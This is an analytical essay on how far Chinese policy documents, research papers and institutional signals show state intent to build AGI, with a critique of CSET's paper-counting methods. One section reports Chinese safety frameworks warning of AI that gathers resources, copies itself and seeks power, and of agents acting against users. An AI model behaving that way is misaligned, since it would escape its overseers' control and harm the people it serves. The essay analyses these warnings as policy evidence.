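Item 11 is the best evidence in any of these texts that a government had something beyond chatbots in mind. It largely overlaps with the work of Beijing's existing institutes. Zhu Songchun was building general agents at BIGAI, and CASIA was working on brain-inspired AI, so the city may have been adopting its scientists' goals as much as giving them new ones. Johnson calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable, but a government can fund exploratory research toward AGI without expecting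 the research to achieve it.

### Grants, tasks and a grading scale

The NSFC's January 2025 guidelines invite grant applications for research on "explainable" and "generalizable" AI. Scientists could apply to study humanlike learning, agents that learn by themselves, and how embodied agents make decisions in complicated physical surroundings. This supports CSET's claim that the state pays for research that could lead to general AI. But a "generalizable" method is one that works on new cases, which is also useful in an ordinary medical scanner.

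The title of Shanghai's April 2025 notice includes "general AI." Johnson calls it a notice on "challenge and leadership" work, which corresponds to the Chinese 揭榜挂帅. Under this system, an agency posts problems, and companies or institutes compete to take them on. Johnson lists five subfields: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

The first task on Shanghai's list is to build computing infrastructure for training embodied AI, along with high-quality datasets and a library of models. An inspector could check whether this task had been completed. Shanghai could want every item for its robot industry alone, though robot datasets might eventually help someone build AGI.

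In October 2024 the National Library of Standards issued a guide for grading embodied intelligence, with AGI as the top grade, G5, according to Hannas and colleagues. The guide shows that AGI is respectable enough to include in an official standards document, but it doesn't commit anyone to reaching G5. Similarly, the standard levels of driving automation don't commit a carmaker to building a car that can drive anywhere without a human driver.

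Some of Johnson's evidence comes from texts that don't use the term AGI. At a June 2025 meeting, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). Johnson says the meeting wrote AGI into national industrial strategy. But "general" here means only that a model isn't limited to one industry. For example, it can answer questions about both cooking and tax law. Companies were already selling such models.

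### AI+ and the 2026 plan

The AI+ initiative sets the most specific numerical targets. According to Arcesati, they are 70 percent penetration of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027, 90 percent by 2030 and ubiquitous deployment by 2035. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, coordinates the initiative.

These targets are less firm than they look. Arcesati calls them aspirational and notes that some observers read them as signals to officials and companies about where to put their effort. It isn't clear what 70 percent penetration would mean, and a province might get most of the way there by counting phones with an AI assistant, though it would at least have something to measure.

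Johnson says the same document ties AGI to milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. His reason is that it promotes agents and foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products, and he calls these abilities "AGI-adjacent". His reading goes further than the text supports, because the milestones measure how widely people use AI, and China could meet all of them with the models of 2025.

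The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, mentions both AI+ and general AI. The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes the sentence on general AI in Chinese and English. In that sentence, the planners encourage new work on multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and call on the country to explore "development paths for general artificial intelligence".

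The part about general AI is twelve characters long in Chinese. By contrast, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, in a March 2026 forum for DigiChina, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, and points to a separate AI+ action plan within it. In the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society says that under AI+ the planners intend to build computing clusters at national hubs, support government purchases of computing services, lower computing costs for smaller companies and create national collections of training data.

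Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, calls the plan long on aspirations and short on specifics. But its AI+ passages at least describe things that a ministry can buy or build.

When China's leaders want an all-out effort, they call for one explicitly. Triolo quotes a call for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies" in a passage that covers high-end processors and basic software. The planners also put embodied AI on the same level as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G. If CSET is right that embodiment is a path to AGI, the state is supporting that path much more strongly than AGI itself.

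Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, notes that general AI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year. She infers that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal. That seems right, since "paths" would be an odd word for something the government expected next year.

Costigan also translates the term as "general-purpose AI". That translation is possible, since 发展路径 can mean a way to develop something that already exists. But Zilan Qian observed that the planners list general AI separately from general-purpose large models. The planners probably meant something beyond those models, though the text doesn't say whether it has to match human ability.

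### "Explore" and "encourage"

Chinese planning documents use different verbs for different levels of commitment. "Implement" (实施) and "build" (建设) mean officials have a job to finish. "Accelerate" (加快) means they should speed up something already under way, and "support" (支持) often comes with money or favorable rules. "Encourage" (鼓励) means the government is inviting companies, scientists or local governments to act, usually without promising to pay for it. "Explore" (探索) means people may try something for which the government has no settled method. This scale is informal, and drafters don't always follow it.

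A passage on self-driving cars in the 2017 plan shows the difference between a task and something to try out. The State Council wanted China to develop the vehicles and form its own technology platform for them, but only to "explore" ways of sharing the cars.

In 2017, the State Council used "explore" both for smart hospitals, which mostly required installing existing technology, and for quantum models of how the brain thinks, which were highly speculative. Readers can therefore infer little from the verb about how likely the planners thought success was. In another passage, the planners encouraged scientists to "explore freely", which comes close to letting them work without direction.

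Some ideas that planners list for exploration do become important. In 2017, they listed sharing self-driving cars as something to explore. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the DigiChina forum that robotaxis had since spread to more than 20 Chinese cities. In the years between, governments went further than exploring the idea by creating test zones, approving pilot programs and writing rules on liability and insurance. If Beijing becomes serious about general AI, more detailed documents, such as rules and pilot approvals, should follow.

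The clause on general AI also doesn't specify who should explore it. Chinese plans often leave out the subject of a sentence, and ministries can usually work out which tasks are theirs. But this task could belong to the science ministry, BIGAI, DeepSeek or all of them.

A commenter on the online post argues that five-year plans matter more than the 2017 plan because they set the criteria for promoting provincial leaders. This is a good argument about the five-year plan's numerical targets, some of which are binding on officials while others are forecasts. But it is hard to see how the Party could base a governor's promotion on how well a province had explored paths to general AI. The post's author thinks the clause on general AI is short because the planners probably don't understand what AGI means. They may instead understand it but not expect it by 2030.

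Even so, the clause could be useful to people who already want AGI. A laboratory director applying for funding can now quote the five-year plan. Murphy notes that the planners also want to give leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches and allocate spending in state-funded projects. A company that wanted to build AGI might be able to use public money for it even if no ministry had decided that it should.

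### What officials say about losing control

Documents about risk are another clue to what officials believe, because a government would have little reason to plan for AI that escapes human control if it thought AI would only ever be a useful tool.

Chinese regulators have been planning for this risk since 2024, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That September, China released an AI safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework states that one cannot rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control.

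The 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that this meant preventing threats to human survival and development.

A third version followed in 2026. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), it contains a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". This sounds much like the recursive self-improvement that Zhipu and other companies were promoting to investors at about the same time.

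These safety frameworks describe human-level or stronger AI more concretely than any of the plans, which never explain what general AI would be able to do. The frameworks describe a system that gathers resources and competes with people, so most of the detailed official Chinese writing about very powerful AI is about its dangers.

The frameworks are weak evidence that officials expect such a system soon. "Cannot be ruled out" is a low standard, and a careful regulator would plan for some disasters it thinks very unlikely. The drafters may also have taken the scenario from foreign researchers. But the warnings have become more specific with each version, as one would expect if officials were taking the possibility more seriously.

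In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He also asked the authorities to watch for both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, roughly those that arise within AI systems and those that result from their use. Xi's words carry far more weight than a regulator's framework, but they are general enough to cover anything from a superintelligence escaping human control to an ordinary robot malfunction.

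"Loss of control" has a similar range of meanings. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. There the phrase seems to mean that an agent does something its user didn't want, such as deleting the wrong files. The regulators' remedies fit that meaning. Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from bad behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

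Officials can also worry about powerful AI without thinking of AGI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. A model that is very good at breaking into computers would justify his concern even if it fell short of AGI.

Most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In a typical example, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites the AI+ initiative's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response as a reason for confidence in developing AI further. Officials with this view could fear losing control of AI and still want more capable systems, so their warnings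 about losing control don't show whether they want AGI.

### How much intent the texts show

A simple test of commitment is whether any official would have failed if the goal were missed. If Chinese factories and hospitals hardly use AI by 2030, the planning agency and many provincial governments will have missed published targets. None of the national texts sets a target for achieving general AI by then.

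By this test, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are still right that the leadership hasn't made AGI a target. Johnson's claim that it is an explicit goal is too strong, though less so since March 2026. National leaders told officials in 2023 to attach importance to general AI and have now put the search for it in the country's main plan. That is open approval, so it is hard to argue that the state is indifferent.

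The texts don't make clear what China's leaders mean by general AI or when, if ever, they expect it. Military and internal Party documents could contain commitments that the public ones lack. Among public documents, the best evidence of a stronger commitment would be a later document following up on the 2026 clause by defining general AI, assigning it to a ministry and setting a budget.

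## What published papers show

China's planners haven't said who should explore general AI, but scientific papers can show who is already doing it. For its fullest study of this kind, in 2023, CSET collected 850 papers by scientists at Chinese institutions on what it called cognitive AI, which tries to reproduce human abilities such as reasoning, memory and common sense. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

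Papers take months of work and other scientists can examine them, but few are explicitly about general AI. Analysts have to decide which ones count, and CSET's conclusion depends heavily on how it decided.

### How CSET chose its papers

CSET's method has eight steps:

1. Write search terms in Chinese and English that cover the field.
2. Run them through journal databases and the internet.
3. Have experts assess the papers that come back and narrow them down.
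4. Use details of the remaining papers, such as their authors, laboratories and funding codes, to search again.
5. Merge the results and work out which names refer to the same people and institutions.
6. Have experts judge what the papers contain and how good they are.
7. Identify the leading people and institutions.
8. Judge the state of the field and where it is heading.

CSET says first searches typically miss relevant work, and that the fourth step, a second round of searching, can double the number of papers found.

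To write the search terms, CSET listed abilities that AI systems lacked or found difficult and sorted them into 12 categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Affective computing | Artificial emotion; reading feelings from faces, body language and text |
| Applications with a human in the loop | Brain-computer interfaces, augmented cognition, human-computer interaction |
| Awareness | Self-consciousness, empathy, moral reasoning, working out what others think |
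| Brain-inspired AI | Models of the brain that go beyond perception |
| Embodiment | Navigation, and robotics as a way to learn from surroundings |
| Generative AI | Large language models and image generators |
| Hardware | Brain-like chips, artificial neurons, memory that also computes |
| Memory | Recall of events and associations |
| Pattern recognition learning | Learning from video, from few examples, by imitation, or by transfer between tasks |
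| Perception | Vision, attention, awareness of a situation, navigation by sight |
| Reinforcement learning and imagination | Planning, games, creativity, control, navigation |
| Sensemaking | Reasoning, causation, common sense, concepts, language |

AI researchers are likely to touch on one of these categories eventually. Navigation alone appears in three, so a paper about a warehouse robot finding its way could qualify in several ways. CSET relied on its experts to exclude routine work, and they rejected thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and teaching. They also rejected an unusually large number on recognizing faces, gaits and emotions, because the technology was old and the motive seemed more political than exploratory.

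A paper could qualify without mentioning AGI or the brain. CSET defended this choice by citing Deng Xiaoping's saying that a cat's color doesn't matter as long as it catches mice.

The first searches returned about 500 papers. CSET wanted to look up their authors' other work, but it didn't have the resources to do this for everyone, so it gave each paper a score:

$$\text{score} = 2E + J + F + C + D$$

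Each letter is 1 if the paper meets its criterion and 0 if not. $E$ is the expert's approval, $J$ is a journal in the top half of the rankings, $F$ is funding from a national body, and $C$ and $D$ are citations and downloads in the top half, adjusted for publication year. A paper needed 3 points to pass, and about a third did.

The expert's opinion affected the result more than its double weight suggests. If a paper has an even and independent chance of meeting each of the other four criteria, it will pass 15 times out of 16 with the expert's approval, because it then needs only one of them. Without that approval it needs three, and it will pass 5 times out of 16.

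CSET seems to have used the score only to choose authors whose other papers it would look for, not to decide which papers to keep. These author searches added about 130 papers, bringing the total to 506. CSET then searched for, among other things, prominent scientists from its earlier studies, relevant funding codes, and work that Chinese AI institutes featured on their websites. Several rounds of pruning left 850 papers.

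### What CSET found

The collection has papers in all 12 categories, and 105 papers fit more than one. CSET takes this as evidence that Chinese scientists are working on every area that might support general AI. It also found 61 papers that discuss AGI without addressing a specific problem. Even if all 61 are among the 850, they make up only about 7 percent of the collection, so CSET's case depends mostly on papers about narrower subjects.

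Nearly all the papers date from 2018 to 2022. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that period, and CSET didn't focus on large language models. The study therefore provides little evidence about the companies that now talk most about AGI.

The papers have more than 2,000 authors. CSET recorded three or four names per paper, usually including the first author and the last, who is often the senior scientist. That gave 1,760 Chinese authors. Ten of them, including Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun, Xu Bo and Zeng Yi, have seven or more papers in the collection. Those four have all spoken publicly about general AI or brain-inspired AI.

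CSET concludes that a broad range of scientists share this research. But 1,515 of the 1,760 scientists, or 86 percent, have only one paper in the collection. The true share is probably a little lower, because CSET left out many middle authors. Someone with one relevant paper in five years may have a lasting interest in general AI, or may have spent a few months teaching a program to recognize objects from fewer examples.

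The papers in CSET's collection list 370 Chinese institutions, with an average of 3.9 papers each. CSET used this list to check its previous work. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues had identified 20 organizations whose public statements suggested a focus on AGI. Seventeen of these appeared in the new collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each. Two of the three missing organizations were brain science centers, which were absent because CSET excluded papers where AI played only a supporting role. The third was Horizon Robotics, a smaller company.

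This check has some value because organizations that talked about AGI could have turned out to have published nothing related to it, which would have made their talk look empty. But the check wasn't independent, since CSET had deliberately searched for scientists from its earlier studies and for papers featured on institutes' websites.

The averages also don't adjust for an institution's size. Large universities publish more than small ones on almost every subject, including general AI. To show that the 17 organizations had an unusual focus on AGI, CSET would need to compare the share of their AI papers that were relevant with the share at other institutions. An institution with six times the average number of relevant papers isn't more focused on AGI if it also has six times the average number of AI papers.

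CSET's finding that foreigners support the research but don't drive it looks sound. Only 66 of the 850 papers listed an American affiliation, and 18 a British one. Many of the American links come from Zhu Songchun's 18 years at the University of California, Los Angeles. Authors listed that university 28 times, and no other foreign institution more than nine times.

### How much of the work is in Beijing

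CSET says that five institutions in Beijing account for 587 of the papers, or 70 percent. They are Peking University, CASIA, Tsinghua University, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and BIGAI, and the figure is the sum of their individual counts:

$$153 + 152 + 139 + 104 + 39 = 587$$

This would be right if no two of the five ever shared a paper. But scientists often write papers with colleagues elsewhere or hold two posts themselves, and each institution then gets credit for the whole paper. CSET's averages show how common this is:

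$$370 \times 3.9 \approx 1{,}440$$

The 850 papers have about 1,440 credits, or 1.7 per paper. The five institutions have 587 of those credits, or 41 percent.

The five institutions' combined share of the papers depends on how often they appeared on the same ones. They probably did so often, because Xu Bo directs CASIA and is also a dean at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and BIGAI works closely with both Peking and Tsinghua. If every paper from Xu's university also listed CASIA, and every BIGAI paper also listed Peking or Tsinghua, the five would have 587 − 104 − 39 = 444 papers, or 52 percent of the collection. Any other overlap would lower this further.

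So 70 percent is a maximum for these five institutions. Beijing is probably still the main center, since CSET's figure leaves out two other Beijing institutions that are among the 12 most prolific.

### CSET's other counts

CSET had used a more mechanical method three years earlier. In *China AI-Brain Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) started with about 22,000 papers from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese academic database. They narrowed these down to papers on brain mapping, brain-computer interfaces and brain-inspired AI. The last group had 561 papers from 2010 to 2019.

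Hannas and colleagues then sorted the 2,191 keywords of those 561 papers by hand into ten categories, such as planning and the memory of past events. They discarded keywords too generic to classify and papers that had only such keywords, which left 352 papers. They concluded that Chinese researchers were addressing the hard problems of the field, "or at least" appreciated them. The qualification is sensible, since keywords show what a paper is about but not whether the research made progress.

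The January 2025 brief on critics of large language models used a much smaller set of papers. Hannas and colleagues wanted to know whether the critics' doubts had led to research on alternatives. They searched for papers published since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and large language models, and found 35 in CSET's own database and 43 more on the web. The lead analyst rejected 15 of these 78 as off topic. An expert reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24.

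Some of the 24 papers are clearly about alternatives to language models, such as Zeng Yi's work on spiking neurons. Others are about improving language models, including a study of more efficient ways to adapt them to new tasks. One is about what ChatGPT could do for economics research, which is hard to see as another path to general AI.

Eleven of the 24 papers have at least one author among five scientists whose opinions the brief quotes (Zhu Songchun, Zeng Yi, Xu Bo, Tang Jie and Zhang Yaqin). Zhu is on six of them. Hannas and colleagues say this adds authenticity to the scientists' statements. It does show that the five work on what they talk about, but it also makes the papers weaker evidence about other scientists.

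Hannas and colleagues again counted papers for the December 2025 report on embodied AI. They searched titles and abstracts from January 2022 to September 2025 for five phrases, such as "embodied intelligence" and its Chinese equivalent, and kept papers with at least one author at a Chinese institution. Tsinghua had the most papers, with 43, followed by Peking University with 26 and Zhejiang University with 17. The counts for the top 12 institutions add up to 199. The only company in the top 25 is China Unicom, a state-owned telephone operator, with 11 papers.

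The number of papers rose briefly in early 2023, then began a longer rise that accelerated sharply in the second quarter of 2025. Hannas and colleagues say the first rise coincided with the appearance of embodied AI centers in Beijing and Shanghai. But according to their timeline, the Beijing center opened in November 2023, too late to explain papers published by March of that year.

A count like this also depends on which terms are in fashion. If a robotics laboratory starts to call its work "embodied AI", the count rises even though the research hasn't changed. If a laboratory doesn't use the phrase in its titles or abstracts, the search misses its papers. BIGAI has worked on embodied agents for years, but it isn't in the top 12. It apparently isn't in the top 25 either, since Hannas and colleagues describe the rest of the 25 as universities.

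### Would the papers look different without a national effort?

Imagine that Beijing had no interest in AGI. China would still have an enormous number of AI researchers, who would read the same foreign papers as everyone else and look for problems that their colleagues found interesting. Many would work on reasoning, planning, vision, or learning from few examples, since those were leading problems in the field. An analyst who searched for those subjects would easily find several hundred papers. One school at Wuhan University published more than 850 AI papers in 2020 alone, so that number from the whole country over five years isn't surprising. (CSET wasn't trying to find every relevant paper, so the real total is presumably higher.)

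The CSET study is weak evidence of a national effort. Its experts chose the papers for their relevance, so that relevance can't also show that Chinese research leans toward general AI. CSET acknowledges that the collection "is not meant to" represent Chinese AI research as a whole. It also says it looked for work that leads to AGI "by design or default". Work that leads there by default needs no plan and would exist in any country with enough computer scientists.

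CSET could reply that motives don't matter much, because if these abilities are what general AI needs, China is getting closer to it whether or not the authors care. That is a reasonable argument about where Chinese research may lead, but not about what the state wants, and it assumes that CSET chose the right abilities.

The Chinese result would be much more impressive if CSET had applied the same eight steps to Britain or South Korea and found far fewer papers in proportion to each country's AI research. CSET says a comparison with other countries' efforts would be useful but wasn't a goal of the study.

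A 2021 article by Hannas and Chang comes closest to comparing China with other countries. Authors with only Chinese affiliations wrote 26 percent of the papers accepted for a leading AI conference in 2020, and teams from China and elsewhere wrote another 24 percent. At a second conference, Tsinghua rose from 13th place in 2019 to 7th in 2020, behind six American institutions. These figures show that China is very strong in AI, but not that it is more interested in AGI than other countries. They also make it less surprising that a search for advanced topics turns up many Chinese papers.

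In the same article, Hannas and Chang say the 352 papers on brain-inspired AI show that Chinese research "aligns with worldwide scientific aspirations". If Chinese scientists work on the same problems as scientists elsewhere, their choice of problems is weak evidence of a special Chinese goal.

Analysts can also check whether research changed after the government acted. The 2023 study doesn't allow this comparison because its papers begin in 2018, the year after the State Council's AI plan. But the 2020 study covers a decade, and in March 2016 China approved a 15-year brain project that prioritized brain-inspired AI. The number of papers on that subject rose from 58 in 2015 to 102 in 2016, which Hannas and colleagues call the anticipated spike.

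The count then fell to 80 in 2017 and reached 112 in 2019. Starting from 8 in 2010, it grew by an average of about 49 percent a year up to 2015 and about 18 percent a year from then until 2019. In absolute terms, growth was slightly faster in the later period, at 13 or 14 extra papers a year compared with 10. Neither comparison shows a clear change of direction in 2016. A project approved in March was also unlikely to have produced much new research by December. Some of the important papers of 2016 were reviews of the field and descriptions of the brain project itself, which scientists can write much faster than they can produce new research.

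In the 2020 study, co-author Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist, wrote that many new institutes opened after the state called for brain-inspired research in 2016. She wrote that the more provincial ones "were happy to take the extra funding" and continued the research they were already doing. But she also described a core of scientists genuinely interested in the subject, many of whom led the new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai.

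The same pattern probably holds for papers on general AI. A government program can produce many papers with the right label without changing what most of their authors do. A smaller group may use the opportunity to pursue a goal it really holds, so counting papers does not show how many researchers share that goal.

Hannas and Chang report that in January 2018 the National Natural Science Foundation listed nine kinds of grant for AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience, including models of attention and memory. An analyst could count the grants of each kind and see whether they grew faster than grants for the rest of AI. Faster growth would show that the state had chosen this research over other work, though it might have done so for reasons other than AGI.

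The papers support the more limited claim that some prominent Chinese scientists who say they are working toward general AI have published research that fits what they say, over several years and in respectable journals. CSET goes further in its one-page summary of the study, where it says China is moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy", a claim that would need evidence about the state.

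### Why CSET relied on experts

CSET argues that counting every paper a database automatically labels AI wouldn't work for general AI, although it would avoid many of these problems and let anyone with access to the database repeat the count and do the same for other countries. AI isn't a well-defined discipline, "advanced" AI is even less so, and no clear line separates innovative research from routine progress. A person who knows the field can recognize an original paper on reasoning even when the title is dull.

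BIGAI's absence from the embodied AI table supports this argument. A simple phrase search missed one of the most obvious organizations in China, which an expert would have included.

Chinese researchers are also hard to identify in English-language papers, because a name that is usually distinctive in characters loses much of that information in the Roman alphabet. The name 朱松纯 becomes Zhu Songchun, and then often "S. Zhu", which many people share. Even with decades of experience with the problem, CSET's analysts could not match 30 percent of first authors on English-language papers with their names in characters, and a program that merged everyone called S. Zhu would do much worse.

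CSET offers its spreadsheet and all 850 papers for inspection, but says its decisions about what to include rested on expert opinion that "cannot be reproduced externally". Someone who inspects the papers can judge whether each one belongs, but can't tell whether another expert would have chosen different ones.

CSET could make its method more convincing by having two experts rate the same papers separately, without seeing the authors' names, and reporting how often they agreed. It could also publish a sample of the rejected papers. If outsiders couldn't tell these from the accepted papers, the study would have a serious problem.

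CSET gives several other caveats. Countries don't usually publish their strategic research. The team had no access to the full text of Chinese theses, although their titles suggested that more of them might be on topic than the journal articles were. It didn't have time to go through all the bibliographies, and it left most research on brain-computer interfaces for another study. It also assumed that AGI would be reached by imitating human thought, which it says may not be the quickest or most likely path. Most of these limits would make the study miss relevant work, so they don't weaken its claim that such work exists.

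### What independent counts add

China leads the world in both the number of AI publications and the citations they receive, according to ARY News' *China tops AI patents, publications in new Stanford report* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Citations show that other researchers found a paper useful, or at least felt they had to mention it. The most-cited papers are a harder test, because a country can't reach the top just by publishing a lot of mediocre work. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reports from the same index that China and the United States together produced most of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. China's share was 41 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

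China publishes more than any other country, but the United States still leads by other measures. Caixin Global credits the United States with 50 notable AI models and China with 30. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) reports that American patents receive more than half of all citations from later patents.

Paper counts by subject can also change quickly. CIW reports that China published 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025, compared with 394 from the United States, a sharp reversal from the year before. The two countries' deeper goals are unlikely to have reversed within a year. Conference deadlines, new grants or a change in popular terms could all affect these counts.

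Stanford's figures allow international comparison, unlike CSET's, but they cover AI in general, so a paper on detecting potholes counts as much as one on common sense. They do show that China has plenty of capable researchers, so a shortage of them is not a reason to dismiss its claims about general AI. Finding out whether those researchers are unusually interested in AGI would require counting papers on general AI in several countries under the same rules.

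### Poor and fake papers

CSET says that poor or fake scholarship has "plagued China for decades". Bad papers distort simple counts of papers the most, because a paper on an invented robot-learning experiment counts as much as one on a real experiment. An institute that rewards its staff for each publication may also get many papers with little substance.

A collection that experts have read should be less affected. But three of the five criteria in CSET's score were journal rank, citations and downloads, and people can manipulate at least the last two by citing their friends' papers or downloading a file many times. This is another reason to give the expert's opinion extra weight.

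AI has made the problem worse. In July 2026 CNKI said it had found journals publishing papers that named AI tools such as DeepSeek and Google's Gemini as authors. According to MLex's *China's largest academic database bars AI authors, igniting debate over copyright* (2026), CNKI had begun to remove these papers. They were easy to find because they listed the tools openly, and papers that use the same tools without listing them are harder to find.

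Papers count as evidence of commitment largely because they are hard to write. If a model can produce a passable survey of embodied AI in an afternoon, a rise in the number of surveys is much weaker evidence of how many people have devoted themselves to the subject. This problem affects the count for the December 2025 report, since the fastest growth came in 2025, but CSET's 2023 collection mostly predates such models.

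### What foreigners can still read

Analysts also need access to the papers. In March 2023, four months before CSET's study came out, CNKI began telling foreign libraries that it would cut off part of its service. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* attributes the decision to a reported directive from Chinese security services, who wanted to stop sensitive information from leaving the country. Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study. Here's why* quotes the online regulator's earlier accusation that CNKI had exposed "important scientific and technological achievements, and key technological trends", the kind of trends CSET was looking for.

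Much of CNKI's service came back a year later. The University of California's libraries regained Chinese theses and statistical yearbooks in March and April 2024, according to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). That should help with one of CSET's caveats, because users of a library that pays for the theses can now read them. But CDL also says that CNKI had temporarily removed some journal articles for a separate copyright review, and users couldn't find these in a search. East View's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2023), a notice from CNKI's distributor with later updates, lists what had returned by April 2024, and the list doesn't include patents or the citation database.

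If articles disappear from the database, a count made in 2026 could be lower than one made in 2022 even if Chinese scientists had published more. The articles under copyright review may be unrelated to AI, but analysts who can't see them can't check.

Foreign databases also change. CSET's *Counting AI Research* warns that results can differ depending on whether a count includes CNKI. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that ETO's collection lost about 7 percent of its publications when it dropped Web of Science, a commercial source. The loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so it shouldn't make China look weaker relative to other countries. But it is a reason not to compare CSET's 2023 and 2025 totals directly.

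Outsiders can't repeat CSET's searches. The collection CSET searched holds more than 280 million articles, and licensing restrictions prevent its release, according to ETO's *Documentation*. The public can use a dashboard based on the collection, but it covers only research in English, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, so it omits the Chinese-language journals where CSET did much of its work.

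CSET argues that secrecy can hurt the country that practices it, because rivals who can't read its research may assume the worst and respond to a threat that doesn't exist. CSET's example is the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans believed the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did. If China's research on general AI is mostly ordinary computer science, Beijing has a good reason to let foreigners see it.

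### What companies don't publish

CSET's counts favor universities. None of the 12 most prolific institutions in the 2023 study is a company. In the embodied AI report, Hannas and colleagues note that many companies published only a few papers each and so don't appear in the table. Professors need publications for their careers, whereas a company may prefer to keep a useful method to itself or describe it on its website. Ranking institutions by number of papers would probably put a middling university department ahead of DeepSeek.

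CSET's four studies can't show whether the leading Chinese laboratories publish less than they used to, because each covers different subjects and years. Some companies still disclose a lot, as DeepSeek did about its sandboxes and Tang Jie did about Zhipu's software. But Tang did so in a post, which a search of academic journals would miss.

If a laboratory stopped publishing, its score in a count like CSET's would fall just as its work became more important. An analyst who followed individual researchers would be more likely to notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly guessed that their work had become secret. In its 2023 study, CSET found 32 authors with five or more papers on subjects related to general AI. If many of them stopped publishing at about the same time while keeping their jobs,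 outsiders would learn more about a hidden program from that than from another few hundred papers.

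## What institutions, money and computing power show

In 2022, Hannas and colleagues proposed a system for monitoring China's progress toward general AI. Its warning signs included the disappearance of researchers. They also included new buildings, foreign recruits, bigger budgets and more computing power, which a count of papers would not show. These signs are useful because a laboratory needs staff and chips even if it publishes nothing.

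### The 2022 monitoring system

The team called the system a "watchboard" and built a prototype. It works roughly like this:

1. Start with about 30 organizations, ten for each of three approaches: mainstream methods such as large models, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces or brain-like chips.
2. Add people, including Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found by searching Chinese journals.
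3. Record who works where and who writes with whom, so that analysts can see networks.
4. Regularly search this database, a large collection of scientific papers, news feeds and the internet for keywords in Chinese and English.
5. Send an alert when something turns up, and have a person decide whether it matters.

Hannas and colleagues thought about 11 people could run it, six of them linguists. Errors in the first keyword list show why they wanted so many linguists. The list translates "embodiment" as 体现, an ordinary verb meaning "show" or "reflect". AI researchers use 具身, so a search for 体现 would return many irrelevant articles and miss most of the relevant ones. The list translates "architecture search", a way of designing neural networks automatically, as 建筑搜索, which means a search for buildings. It also includes the "relative strength index (RSI)", a measure that stock traders use, perhaps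 because someone confused it with recursive self-improvement. The team called the list a first attempt, and these mistakes are easy to fix.

Deciding what the system should measure was harder. Analysts who follow a nuclear weapons program know roughly what steps it has to take, so they can tell that a country enriching uranium to 90 percent is closer to a bomb than one enriching it to 5 percent. Nobody had a similar list for general AI. Researchers disagreed about the goal, no country had reached it, and no clear line separated ordinary from advanced AI. The team therefore settled for finding out "who in China is taking what steps" and left numerical measures for later.

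A step toward general AI can also serve other goals. As with founders' speeches, such a step is evidence of an AGI program only if it would be less likely without one.

| Sign | How it could appear without an AGI program | What would make it more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| New buildings | A city wants AI companies and jobs | A laboratory much too large for its known projects |
| Recruits from abroad | Good universities always want them | Contracts or job notices that mention AGI |
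| Statements of intent | They attract money and staff | The same goal over many years, with people assigned to it |
| More computing power | Ordinary customers need it | One developer gets most of it for months |
| Researchers who disappear from view | They retire or join a company | Several close colleagues disappear at once |
| More articles that define "intelligence" | The subject is in fashion | Very little |
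| More monkeys bred for research | Drug testing and neuroscience need them | Very little |

Even an explicit aim of building AGI can mislead. In 2018 the Chinese company Horizon Robotics opened a "General AI Lab" in Silicon Valley, and its job notices said the lab's mission was to build AGI. But the company's main business is chips for cars, and it does not appear in CSET's 2023 collection of papers.

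### Xiamen and the problem of adding up weak signs

Hannas and colleagues tried the system on Xiamen University, whose artificial-brain project had ended in 2011. They listed eight data points to support their judgment that the university was returning to AGI research.

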